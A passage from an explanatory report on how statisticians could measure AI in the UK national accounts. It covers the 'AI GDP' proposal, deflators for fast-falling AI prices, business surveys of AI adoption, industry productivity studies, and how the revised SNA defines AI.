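The list would be more useful to the ONS as a guide to which companies to survey than as a source of totals. DSIT identifies each company by its registration number, so the ONS could look for the same companies in its own business register and surveys. Cambridge Econometrics' *Defining and measuring the UK digital economy* similarly joined the official register to lists built from web text. Matching won't always be simple, because one survey return can cover several registered companies.

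The ONS could then ask the companies on the list about their AI sales, perhaps through the Digital Economy Survey, and replace the staff-share estimates with reported figures. It would also need to survey a random sample of companies not on the list to estimate the AI sales the web search misses. In the earlier invented example, UK suppliers produced £8 billion of business software and cloud services, of which £800 million was AI. If the £800 million came only from companies on the list and the sample suggested another £100 million from other companies, the AI share of that output would rise from 10% to about 11%.

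The list would help much less with the other entries in that example. It leaves out foreign suppliers with no UK company, so it could not have provided the £700 million figure for AI imports. It also does not record who bought the AI, so the ONS would need other data to balance supply against use.

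## Valuing AI output at constant quality: the "AI GDP" proposal

The ONS's account and the government's company list both measure AI by what people pay for it, but the same money now buys far more. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for about four hundredths of a cent. A business that switched to the newer model and kept asking the same questions would have cut its spending by more than 99%, and sales figures alone would show AI output shrinking.

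National accountants use a price index called a deflator to remove price changes from a value and leave the change in volume. For a product that keeps improving, the index also needs a quality adjustment, which counts an improvement at an unchanged price as a price cut. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) apply both methods to the whole US AI sector and conclude that its output grew more than twentyfold in each of the last two years. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. He also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

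### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey define AI production as inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and the development of new models, or training for short, which they count as investment in "model capital". Nobody publishes the volume of either, so they estimate both from electricity use.

The "AI GDP" proposal starts with projections of the power used by US AI data centres. It uses the power rating of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran, then multiplies those hours by the going rent for each type. This gives a value for all the computing, including what companies do on their own chips. Weighting the same hours by each chip's speed gives physical capacity, expressed as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

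Korinek and McKelvey check their estimates against worldwide chip sales, which imply that spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. Their US figures from the power data are 145% and 142%. They think the two methods agree after allowing for the difference in geographic coverage, though the 2024 gap is large for geography to explain.

Very little is known about how companies divide their computing between inference and training, so the paper assumes an even split. The estimate also requires a price for each half.

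The prices for inference come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models by the token (a fragment of a word). The data group models into tiers by their scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) and give the lowest price in each tier. Within a tier, that price fell by about 97% a year. Answers also grew longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so the cost of an answer fell by about 94% a year. This method only requires identifying the cheapest model that reaches the old score, without estimating how much better a new model is than an old one.

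For training, Korinek and McKelvey use an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two thirds a year. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled each year, and each unit of it could do nearly three times as much training as a year earlier, so training output grew about ninefold a year. The capacity figure already includes improvements in chips, as does the token price used for inference, so the paper does not count them again.

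| US results | What it measures | 2024 growth | 2025 growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing spending | AI production at current prices | 145% | 142% |
| Computing capacity | Physical computing, in H100s | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | Volume of inference and training | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| Nominal AI GDP | AI output less inputs from outside, at current prices | 145% | 145% |
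| Real AI GDP | The same, in volume terms | 2,600% | 2,658% |

The figure of over 2,000% therefore refers to AI production, and the AI GDP figure is higher. The production figure is a plain average of growth in inference (about 3,800%) and in training (about 780%). It would be about 1,800% if training took two thirds of the computing, or about 1,750% with an equal split and the Fisher formula, which the paper uses for AI GDP.

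### What "AI GDP" includes

To define AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all the data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island, which imports electricity and human labour. The island's GDP is what it produces less what it imports. In 2025 it produced $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, and imported $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labour, which leaves $251 billion. The widely repeated figure of $250 billion comes from this calculation. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post on the work, describes the $250 billion as spending on computing power, but that spending was $219 billion.

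AI GDP also differs from the AI sector's GVA, because the national accounts treat wages as part of value added and the island treats them as an import. Adding the wages back gives $262 billion. This figure still omits the pay of the researchers who develop the models, since the paper values training only at the cost of computing.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the $164 billion for AI services from computing rather than sales, adding 50% to the value of inference computing. They take this markup from data on AI companies' margins. *Is Software Eating the World* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) puts actual worldwide revenue from AI software and services in 2025 at $72 billion, or about $206 billion including AI features sold inside older software. Compared with those totals, $164 billion for the US alone looks high. Part of the difference is deliberate, because a measure based on computing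 also includes free chatbots, which bring in no subscription revenue. Korinek and McKelvey consider this an advantage of their method.

### An invented example: spending doubles, the price falls by 90%

A hypothetical economy produces £1,000 billion a year, including £1 billion of AI services that households buy from domestic suppliers. The next year, households spend £2 billion on AI, the price of a fixed capability falls by 90%, and nothing else changes. Each pound buys ten times as much AI and households spend twice as many pounds, so the volume of AI is 20 times what it was, a rise of 1,900%.

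AI is only 0.1% of this economy, but its effect on growth can be large, depending on which year's prices the statisticians use.

| Prices used | Economy in year 1, £ billion | Economy in year 2, £ billion | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 prices | 999 + 1 = 1,000 | 999 + 20 = 1,019 | 1.9% |
| Year 2 prices | 999 + 0.1 = 999.1 | 999 + 2 = 1,001 | 0.2% |
| Fisher index (geometric average of the two) | | | 1.0% |

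The ONS values each year's production at the previous year's prices and links the years into a chain, which would give 1.9%. The US uses the Fisher index, which would give 1.0%. If the deflator missed the price fall entirely, all three methods would give 0.1%. The choice of formula hardly matters for most products, because their relative prices change slowly, but for AI it could matter more than anything that happened in the rest of the economy that year.

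Updating the prices every year limits the problem. If AI spending doubles again and the price falls by another 90%, the ONS's method gives growth of 3.8% in the third year. If the ONS still used first-year prices, it would count AI as £400 billion and the economy would appear to grow by 37%. The UK faces this risk in practice because the ONS keeps using older prices for the latest periods until it has balanced new supply and use tables.

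Out-of-date prices can distort the level of real AI GDP. The paper's estimate for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 prices, roughly the size of the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought anything like that much AI at 2023 prices. The growth rates can still be informative, but dividing that level by US GDP would be meaningless.

The example also assumes that households buy the AI. If businesses buy it as an input, the extra £19 billion of AI output (at first-year prices) is cancelled by an extra £19 billion of inputs, and GDP grows only if the businesses produce more with it. Korinek and McKelvey therefore give only an upper bound for the effect on US growth, which is 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if every improvement in AI passed straight through to final products. They do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figures materially.

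Economists disagree about how much AI goes to final buyers. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) assumes that a large share does, since most other firms have only begun to use AI. Bontadini and colleagues think that businesses buy almost all of the direct access to models. Household spending on subscriptions is small. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card data on 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. That averages at most about $10 a year per consumer, or some $3 billion for the country. If final buyers take a large share, most of it must be exports or investment, such as computing that companies buy to develop models.

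### Which price index to use

Statistical offices often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. If a developer keeps its old model at $10 and launches a much better one at $10, this index shows no change. A hedonic index tries to fix this by estimating how much each feature, such as a laptop's memory, adds to the price and tracking the price of a fixed set of features. Bontadini and colleagues doubt that the hedonic method suits AI, where progress often comes in jumps rather than through steady improvement in a stable list of features.

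*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares the methods on posted prices for more than 3,000 models, using benchmark scores in place of product features. In the September 2026 version, prices fell by about 10% a year on a matched-model index and by about 52% after quality adjustment, so the methods that statistical offices apply to software would miss most of the fall.

The table below applies several indices to the same 145% rise in spending on inference.

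| Index | Fall in price per year | Implied growth in inference output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek and McKelvey: cheapest model in each tier | 94% | about 3,800% |
| Roodman: cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% | about 3,100% |
| Zhu: quality-adjusted | 52% | about 410% |
| Bontadini and colleagues: leading models, adjusted for capability | 38.5% | about 300% |
| Zhu: matched-model | 10% | about 170% |
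| Zhu: per completed task | no clear fall | about 145% |

The second row uses the 13-fold annual fall in price that Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It supports the first row, but both rows track the cheapest model that can reach a given score. That is the right price for a buyer who switches as soon as a cheaper model appears. Many businesses can't, because they have to test a new model before relying on it. Korinek and McKelvey also use the price of the tokens customers send to a model, which can move differently from the price of the tokens it writes. Their 94% is therefore probably near the top of the range of price falls that buyers have seen.

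The 38.5% estimate depends on the arbitrary scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bontadini and colleagues divide each leading model's launch price by its score on this index. GPT-5 scores 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, so each GPT-5 token counts as 15% more output. If the index's makers had set the two scores at 50 and 30, the same improvement would count as 67% more output. The estimate is also based on only 19 model releases, with a confidence interval from 14% to 56%.

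The last row bears most directly on what customers pay. Zhu found no established fall in the price of a completed task, because newer "reasoning" models use many more tokens on each one. This is consistent with the Epoch figures, which concern the cheapest way to do what older models could already do. Customers who always choose the newest model may spend as much per task as before and get better work.

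Korinek and McKelvey reply to such doubts that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement in quality. That is true for every index in the table, but for the indices at the bottom, nearly all the growth is extra spending, which ordinary statistics could measure without any quality adjustment.

They also have to assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed about the same, since they measure spending from costs and deflate it with selling prices. If competition reduced margins, some of the fall in prices did not come from greater efficiency. They cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest. In any case, shrinking margins could explain little of a 16-fold annual fall in prices, because a company that gives up a 50% margin can halve its price only once.

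### Whether users value a higher score

A fixed-performance index requires two models with the same benchmark score to be about equally useful, though it doesn't require a model with twice the score to be worth twice as much. Benchmarks can mislead on this, for instance when test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing a model but unfit for a deflator. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for leaked questions, the ranking of models barely changed, but the price index moved by an amount equal to two thirds of its estimated yearly fall.

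Conversable Economist raises a different problem, which is that extra capability may be worth less and less to users. Suppose the translation agency in Leeds used to pay £10 to have AI draft a contract. When the price drops to £1, it also runs its internal emails through the tool, though it would not have paid more than £2 for each. Valuing each email at last year's £10 overstates its worth to the agency at least fivefold. This is a general problem with using old prices, but it gets worse the further prices fall. And if the tool already handled contracts well, a new version that can also solve research-level mathematics may be worth nothing extra to the agency.

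Egan and colleagues found that consumers switch services more often around major model releases, so they seem to care about quality. Yet hardly any of them pay for the more expensive plans that usually come with the most capable models.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people use overpowered models for simple jobs. They describe their figures as a measure of AI's productive capacity, which may not turn into benefits for people. They add that the figures could also understate AI's value, because users may gain far more than they pay.

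Earlier research found that statistics had missed some of the value of the internet and better computer chips, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey agree, but argue that AI could be different. Those technologies helped people work, so available human time limited the gains, whereas AI may replace the labour itself. This is a forecast, so it cannot justify a particular deflator for 2025. Bontadini and colleagues caution that cheap AI adds little to output if it spreads mainly through tasks that were not holding production back.

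### What the UK account could adopt

Spending at current prices is the easiest part to adopt. UK companies' spending on model development already counts as software investment, so showing it on a separate line would fit the ONS's commitment to core national accounts principles. The obstacle is data, because the ONS cannot yet identify data centres separately, and the energy department's estimate of their electricity use covers all computing, not just AI. An electricity-based measure would also miss the AI that UK customers use from data centres abroad.

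The core rules also allow better deflators. The Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), a UK research centre, has already developed new price indices for telecoms, where service quality and data use had risen fast. According to ESCoE's *Telecoms deflators* (2026), prices had fallen far faster than earlier official statistics showed.

But the ONS could not put a fast-falling AI deflator into the thematic account and leave GDP as it is. In the earlier invented example, UK suppliers produced £8 billion of business software and cloud services, of which £800 million was AI. Suppose AI sales double to £1.6 billion, other sales stay at £7.2 billion, and the deflator that GDP uses for the whole product shows no price change. The official volume is £8.8 billion. If the thematic account uses a 90% price fall for AI, AI volume is £16 billion, and the volume of everything else would have to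 be minus £7.2 billion for the parts to add up to the official total.

The ONS should therefore publish the first account in current prices. *Economic estimates digital sector annual 2010 to 2024* explains that the UK government's series already reports GVA both in current prices and with inflation removed, so users are familiar with the difference. Volume estimates could go in a separate experimental table using several price indices, until one is good enough to use in GDP. Bontadini and colleagues use a capabilities index that belongs to Epoch AI, a private research group. They point out that statistics offices and the makers of such benchmarks would have to agree on methods, governance and how often to update the index before it could be used in official statistics.

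Physical computing capacity and the value of free chatbots would both need an extended account. AI GDP departs furthest from the core rules because it treats wages as an import. The ONS could also publish it as an extended account, but the name would lead many readers to mistake it for a share of GDP.

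## Measuring AI by its use and its effects

The ONS's planned account, the government's company list and AI GDP all start from the production of AI. Some economists think most of AI's importance lies with the firms and people who use it. If they are right, even an accurate account of AI products could miss most of AI's importance.

The argument depends on the difference between AI's contribution to GDP and its effect on GDP. The account can estimate the contribution, which is the value UK producers add by making AI. The effect is the gap between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without AI. The translation agency in Leeds, for example, sells £1,000 of translations without AI and £1,150 with a £100 AI subscription.

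| Invented case | AI's contribution to GDP | AI's effect on GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK supplier, whose staff would otherwise have had no work | £100 | £150 |
| UK supplier, whose staff would otherwise have made £90 of other software | £100 | £60 |
| As in the first row, but the agency takes the extra £150 of sales from a rival in York | £100 | £0 |
| Californian supplier | £0 | £50 |
| Californian supplier, and the agency's sales stay at £1,000 | £0 | –£100 |

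With a UK supplier the account would show the same £100 in all three cases, while the effect ranges from nothing to £150.

### Coyle and Poquiz on what product tables miss

In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) compare AI to steam power. If statisticians had compiled supply and use tables during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out. They would have missed the factory system, which changed how people worked, unless they had also counted factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, AI might transform how a drug company develops drugs while the company buys legal and accountancy services just as before. The tables would show only the eventual consequences.

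Job statistics can also miss how AI changes people's work. Coyle and Poquiz describe a newsroom where AI drafts the routine articles and a smaller team of editors checks them. Reporters and editors share one occupation code, so the statistics show the fall in the number of journalists but not the change in the work of those who remain.

Changes in quality are also hard to measure, especially in public services, which statisticians often value by what they cost to provide. If AI helps a hospital diagnose patients more accurately for the same money, measured output may not change. Measured output can even fall when people are better off. If a free chatbot answers a legal question that used to require a £200 consultation, the client is just as well served, but GDP is £200 lower until the client spends the money on something else.

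Coyle and Poquiz also doubt that statisticians can keep valuing assets at cost when AI can produce those assets for almost nothing. If AI let the Leeds agency's developer build its £100 tool in a tenth of the time, it would add only £10 to investment.

Some inputs are hard to trace because they come from several countries. A British firm's AI system may run in data centres abroad, so Coyle and Poquiz want more detailed trade statistics and input-output tables that link countries. Other inputs are free, which leaves no purchase for a product table to record. The ONS found in June 2026 that businesses in manufacturing, retail, hospitality and administrative services most often got their AI as free software, and it says it is considering what this means for GDP.

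The economists Coyle and Poquiz propose collecting statistics on tasks and outcomes. Task statistics would record what people do at work, how long it takes and whether they use AI. Outcome statistics would measure a health service, for instance, by what happens to its patients rather than by how many appointments it provides. They also want to measure the time firms take to produce things, because many past productivity gains came from speed.

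These statistics would come closer to measuring what AI changes, but they would not give a single figure for its part in growth, because faster invoicing and better diagnosis have no common unit in which to add them up. They would also be hard to collect. Coyle and Poquiz suggest, among other things, adding questions about tasks to labour force surveys, but the ONS already struggles to get people to answer its existing one.

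### What UK surveys show

For now, most UK evidence on AI use comes from simpler surveys. The ONS relies mainly on its voluntary, fortnightly Business Insights and Conditions Survey. In the second half of June 2026, 38,637 businesses replied, a response rate of 26.7%. The survey lists technologies, such as large language models and image processing, rather than giving a single definition of AI, and the ONS counts a business as an AI user if it reports using at least one. Among businesses with ten or more employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35%.

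The ONS describes this adoption as relatively shallow, partly because the average number of technologies per user rose only from about 1.4 to about 1.6. That average is weak evidence, because it is lowered by businesses that have just started with a single technology. If the original 12% now used an average of 2.2 technologies and the newer 23% used 1.3, the overall average would still be about 1.6, even though the early users' average had risen by more than half. A company that has gone from one employee using a chatbot to AI agents answering most of its customers may also report only one technology, large language models, throughout.

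In June, the ONS introduced two questions about how much businesses use AI. Among businesses with ten or more employees that use AI, only 10% said they used it extensively, and 15% said more than half their staff used it in their daily work. These shares equal about 3.5% and 5% of all businesses of this size. The ONS treats the results as early indications, and large businesses were often unsure of the answers.

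The government interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone for a separate survey, BIST, between January and April 2026, and published the results in October. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. BIST also covers what businesses spend on AI and how it affects their operating costs and productivity. The spending question is especially useful, since Coyle and Poquiz complain that surveys typically record whether firms use AI but not how much of it they buy.

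Surveys of workers and executives tend to give higher figures than these. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The ONS cites a UK figure of 71% from this research, about twice its own estimate.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Share using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
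| Government survey, first wave (DSIT) | Heads of technology at private businesses with five or more employees | February to May 2025 | 16% |
| Government survey, second wave (BIST) | Businesses | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| ONS business survey | Businesses with ten or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| Worker survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the ONS | UK workers | Early 2026 | 36% |
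| ONS survey of individuals | Employees and self-employed people, about work or education | May to June 2026 | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives, about their UK firms | Published February 2026 | 71% |

### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the gap comes from firm size. In the ONS survey, 49% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 28% of those with fewer than ten. Most businesses are tiny, so a survey that counts every business equally will give a lower figure than one that counts workers or includes mainly large firms.

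Survey estimates of AI use also depend on who responds. For the first wave of the government survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for technology. DSIT acknowledges that this misses "shadow" AI, the tools that staff use without telling anyone. Employees know about their own use, but some in the ONS survey may have used AI only for a course.

The wording of a survey question can greatly affect estimates of AI use. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and started asking about "any business function". The share of users jumped from 10% to 17%, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* by Nathan Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Goldschlag adds that many people use AI without knowing it, because it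 is built into specialised software. Respondents' idea of what AI is also changes as the technology does, so even an unchanged question can produce a false trend.

None of these percentages measures AI spending. Suppose 50 of 100 hairdressers each pay £240 a year for a chatbot, and 10 of 100 insurers each spend £100,000 a year on AI. The hairdressers' adoption rate is five times as high, but the insurers spend more than 80 times as much in total.

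### What firms say AI has done for them

Firms' reports of AI's effects vary just as widely. In the first government survey, 75% of businesses using AI told DSIT that it had improved their workforce's productivity. When DSIT asked specifically whether employees' overall productivity had increased since they adopted AI, only 56% said yes. And 77% had seen no change in revenue.

Yotzov and colleagues, by contrast, found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. Even if every executive who did report an effect worked at a firm that used AI, they would make up only about 15% of those firms, far below DSIT's 56%. One possible reason for the gap is that a technology manager may notice that a task takes less time, while a finance director sees no change in sales per employee.

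Both could be right. If the translators in Leeds finish their work at three o'clock instead of five but the agency sells no more translations, they produce more per hour of effort. But unless the agency cuts their paid hours or wages, it has no measurable gain, and its GVA has fallen by the cost of the subscription.

Businesses' answers to the ONS show little sign of large job losses. In June 2026, 63% of businesses using AI to improve their operations said it had not changed their headcount, while 6% reported a decrease and 1% an increase. These answers don't show what happened to jobs at businesses that lost customers to a rival with better AI.

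Self-reports may also become less reliable. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it is to separate AI's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. Firms' reasons for using AI are not a dependable guide to its effects either. A July 2026 BEA working paper, reported by TechInformed, compared early users' reasons with later outcomes in their industries and found no consistent match.

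### An index of AI use from providers' data

AI companies already meter what their customers use, and this data could help overcome the limits of surveys. In Brookings' *Counting AI*, Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose a Generative AI Intensity Index for the US that combines the two sources. Providers would report how much text, imagery or other output their models produced. Statisticians would convert these amounts into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent", and break them down by the customer's industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, could set rules for counting tokens and protecting privacy.

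The index would be much faster than an annual account, and firms would have no extra forms to fill in. It would also measure how heavily they use AI, which the ONS has only just begun to ask about. Makridis and Brynjolfsson suggest that if AI use surged in legal services, for example, the government could prepare for changes in lawyers' jobs.

But tokens are a poor measure of useful work because newer models often use more of them per task, so the index could rise while firms get no more done. A provider also may not know who the final user is. If a software company buys access to a model and sells a drafting tool to solicitors, the provider would record the tokens under software. The index would also miss AI that firms run on their own computers, unless they agreed to report it. Another problem for the UK is that most of the data would come from American companies.

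Makridis and Brynjolfsson also argue that if productivity growth stayed low while the index showed heavy AI use, AI might be producing benefits that GDP does not measure. But firms could equally be using AI heavily and getting little from it, and the index alone could not show which was happening.

Their explanation for weak early results is more persuasive. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit from AI, and accountants treat most of that spending as a running cost. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Goldschlag cites evidence of it among US manufacturers that adopted AI. The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from today's surveys that AI doesn't work, but a dip doesn't prove that a rise will follow.

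### BEA's comparison of industries

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, BEA economists Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels try to detect AI's effects in the national accounts without asking firms about those effects. They sort industries by how many companies use AI, then check whether growth in the heavier users changed after AI use began to grow rapidly.

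The figures for AI use come from Census Bureau surveys, which report it for 19 broad sectors. Any use counts, including testing. Sectors in the top quarter for AI use in 2022 are classed as AI-intensive. These are information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and private education. To qualify, a sector needed only about 7% of its companies to use AI.

Highfill and Samuels then apply a method called difference-in-differences to 61 industries within these sectors, from 1998 to 2023. For industry *i* in sector *s* and year *t*, the model is:

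growth(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *c*(*t*) + *b* × AI-intensive(*s*) × after-2021(*t*) + error

Here *a* is the industry's usual growth and *c* is the effect of anything that affected all industries that year. After accounting for both, *b* is the extra growth of AI-intensive industries in 2022 and 2023. The estimates of *b* match the change in the average growth rate of AI-intensive industries minus the change in that of the others.

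| Average per year | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, to 2021 | Others, 2022–23 | Estimate of *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in total factor productivity, % | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | –0.41 | 2.15 |
| Growth in labour productivity, % | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Labour's contribution to output growth, percentage points | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.94 | –0.76 |

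Total factor productivity is the part of output that labour, capital and purchased inputs do not explain. In AI-intensive industries, it grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than the model would otherwise predict, and labour contributed less to output growth. Highfill and Samuels conclude that AI appears to raise productivity and save labour, but stress that the results are preliminary. They also find that employment of workers under 25 rose relative to those aged 25 to 44, but do not treat this as conclusive.

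The averages suggest an explanation other than AI. About two fifths of the gap in total factor productivity comes from a decline in the other industries, and so does nearly all of the gap in labour productivity, which barely changed in the AI-intensive industries. Labour's contribution rose in the AI-intensive industries, but much more in the others. The comparison group includes restaurants, hotels and transport, which were still recovering from the pandemic. The method assumes that such shocks affect both groups equally, which is hard to believe for 2022 and 2023.

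The estimate is also so large that AI alone is unlikely to explain it. If AI users produced a fifth of an industry's output, their productivity would have to grow 10 percentage points a year faster to raise the industry's productivity growth by 2 points. Some AI-intensive industries also produce AI, and Highfill and Samuels don't separate producing it from using it.

They tested one alternative, sorting sectors by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, which replaces education with finance in the top group and leaves the other four sectors unchanged. The productivity estimate falls from 2.1 to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The new estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original one, but a result that depends this much on the choice between two sectors is fragile. The labour-saving result still holds, though it has the same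 problem with the pandemic recovery.

A follow-up paper by Highfill and Samuels, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, finds that higher AI intensity is associated with lower prices for buyers, partly because of lower labour and materials costs. If AI is the cause, some of the gain goes to customers, and an account in current prices would record that gain as lower sales.

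### What the thematic account could add

The best defence of thematic accounts is that studies like these lack basic data on spending. Highfill and Samuels say they have not measured how much industries spend on AI or how its quality has changed. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* had already noted that most research concerned AI's use and that little was known about its production. Coyle and Poquiz themselves call for data on firms' AI purchases as a first step, and think that recording AI as an input would make productivity analysis easier. Their argument supports an AI account as a starting point, though they want much more.

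A thematic account with a full use table would show each industry's spending on AI. Researchers could then examine whether productivity grew faster in industries where AI spending grew faster, instead of dividing industries into high and low users. They could also separate the industries that make AI from those that buy it.

Spending data would also allow growth accounting, which estimates an input's contribution to output growth as roughly its share of costs multiplied by the growth in its volume. If AI services were 0.5% of law firms' costs and their volume grew by 40%, they would account for 0.2 percentage points of the growth in law firms' output. Estimating the volume would require a good price index for AI. Any benefit beyond what the firms paid would still be included in total factor productivity, mixed with everything else that affects it.

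Firm-level data would be even more useful, because firms in the same industry differ so much. The ONS has a new dataset linking employers to their employees, which it hopes to use to study how AI affects both. If it also asked businesses what they spend on AI, the answers could be used both to compile the account and to compare firms. BIST includes a spending question, but its 3,503 interviews are too few to support estimates for detailed industries.

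Spending data cannot show what would have happened without AI. Suppose the account showed law firms doubling their AI spending while their productivity rose by 3%. AI might have caused the increase, or productive firms might simply have had more money to spend on AI. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) met this problem when it found a link between using AI and keeping costs down in UK data. It could not tell from the data whether AI had reduced what firms spent on outside services, or whether firms that already had low costs were keener to adopt AI.

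To separate the two, researchers need to compare firms that got AI with similar firms that did not, or that got it later. For example, a company could give a tool to randomly chosen offices first and compare them with the rest. Even a perfect experiment would miss the £150 of work that the York agency lost to its rival in Leeds. To estimate AI's effect on the whole economy, economists also have to make assumptions about where displaced customers and workers go, and the accounts cannot supply those assumptions.

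## What counts as AI, and how much of a mixed product is AI

Before anyone can compare industries' spending on AI, statisticians have to decide which products to include and how much of each product to count when only part of it is AI. The international rules now contain a definition that is useful for choosing products, but they contain almost no guidance on the AI share, which can change the total even more.

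### How the rules came to define AI

The 2008 SNA does not define AI, so the people updating it began with definitions already in use. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* (DZ.7), a guidance note from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, lists seven. France's definition covers all technologies meant to computerise mental tasks that people used to do, which, read literally, includes a payroll program. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, names particular technologies such as machine learning and speech recognition, so its definition excludes a payroll program that follows hand-written rules. The American definition includes hardware.

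The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts accepted that there was a case for including hardware but, for practical and analytical reasons, recommended treating AI as software. It also proposed widening intellectual property products, the asset class that includes software. The 2008 System of National Accounts defines these products as knowledge that the owner can sell or use, whereas an AI system also carries out tasks.

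The UN Statistical Commission adopted the new edition of the SNA in March 2025. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, the draft of that edition's chapter on digital matters, defines AI as the ability of a computer program, or of a system that a program controls, to perform "recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction that emulate human recognition, reasoning, and communication". One or two of these abilities must be enough, although the definition could be read as requiring all four. The chapter's examples of AI include fraud detection and face recognition, and neither needs to communicate in any human sense.

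The new edition places AI in an asset class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". It encourages countries to show AI as a separate item within that class, but doesn't require them to. AI already counted as software, so the new item makes AI more visible without adding to GDP.

A 2021 United Nations draft of DZ.7 included the cost of producing training data in the value of AI that a firm builds for itself. The final note excludes this cost because the new rules also treat data as an asset, so the same cost could be counted twice. Ten respondents to a 2022 United Nations consultation had opposed the exclusion, largely because they expected software and data to be hard to separate in practice. The draft chapter allows an exception for data that a firm assembles only to build one AI program and cannot use again.

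Suppose a firm spends £6 million on programming a model and £4 million on reusable training data. Under the new rules, the firm records £6 million of AI and £4 million of data if it keeps the model for its own use. If it sells the model outright for £10 million, the buyer records £10 million of AI. Under the 2008 rules, which the first UK account will probably follow, the ONS will have to decide whether to count the £4 million as part of the model.

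The draft chapter also suggests assuming a long life for many AI programs, because they can improve with use. This assumption fits a warehouse robot that learns its way around better than it fits a chatbot model that its developer replaces within a year.

### Four test cases

A chatbot subscription plainly involves AI, but the new item for AI software doesn't capture it because that item records only assets. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation on the Draft 2025 SNA*, someone commenting on the draft chapter complained that its section on AI left out AI services. The proposed remedy was to mention "artificial intelligence computing services" in the paragraph on cloud computing. A thematic account therefore needs to cover both the AI models that software developers own and the AI services they sell.

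The boundary between a service and an asset may also change. The draft chapter treats a one-year software licence that renews automatically as an asset, as it does a longer licence. If the translation agency in Leeds switched from a monthly plan to such a licence, some of its AI spending could count as investment, even though its translators would use the same tool.

A graphics chip is not AI under the SNA definition, because it is not a program and does not come with one. Highfill and colleagues would include such chips because developers can't train large models without them. If the ONS does the same, it will need to know what buyers use the chips for, since the same chip can train a language model or run a video game.

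Software that recognises faces in photographs meets the definition of AI, but a phone that includes it does not count as AI. The United Nations draft classifies equipment containing AI as equipment. DZ.7 gives the example of a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor. The accounts record the purchase of a tractor, and the AI asset stays with the firm that owns the software. A compiler who wanted to count part of a phone's price as AI could compare the prices of similar phones with and without AI features, but this stops working once every new phone has them.

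The hardest case is a spreadsheet with an AI assistant. The assistant fits the definition and most of the spreadsheet does not, although an ordinary forecasting function does make predictions. If the spreadsheet costs £20 a month and the assistant is an optional £5 extra, AI makes up 20% of the full package's price. If the supplier later gives everyone the assistant and charges everyone £25, the assistant no longer has a separate price. The compiler could keep using 20%, but some customers never open the assistant and others may have bought the package only to get it.

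The ONS has a list of product categories relevant to AI, but a category on the list can still be mostly something else. Compilers can therefore use the list to decide where to look for AI, but not to work out how much of each category is AI.

### Surveys, company accounts and job adverts

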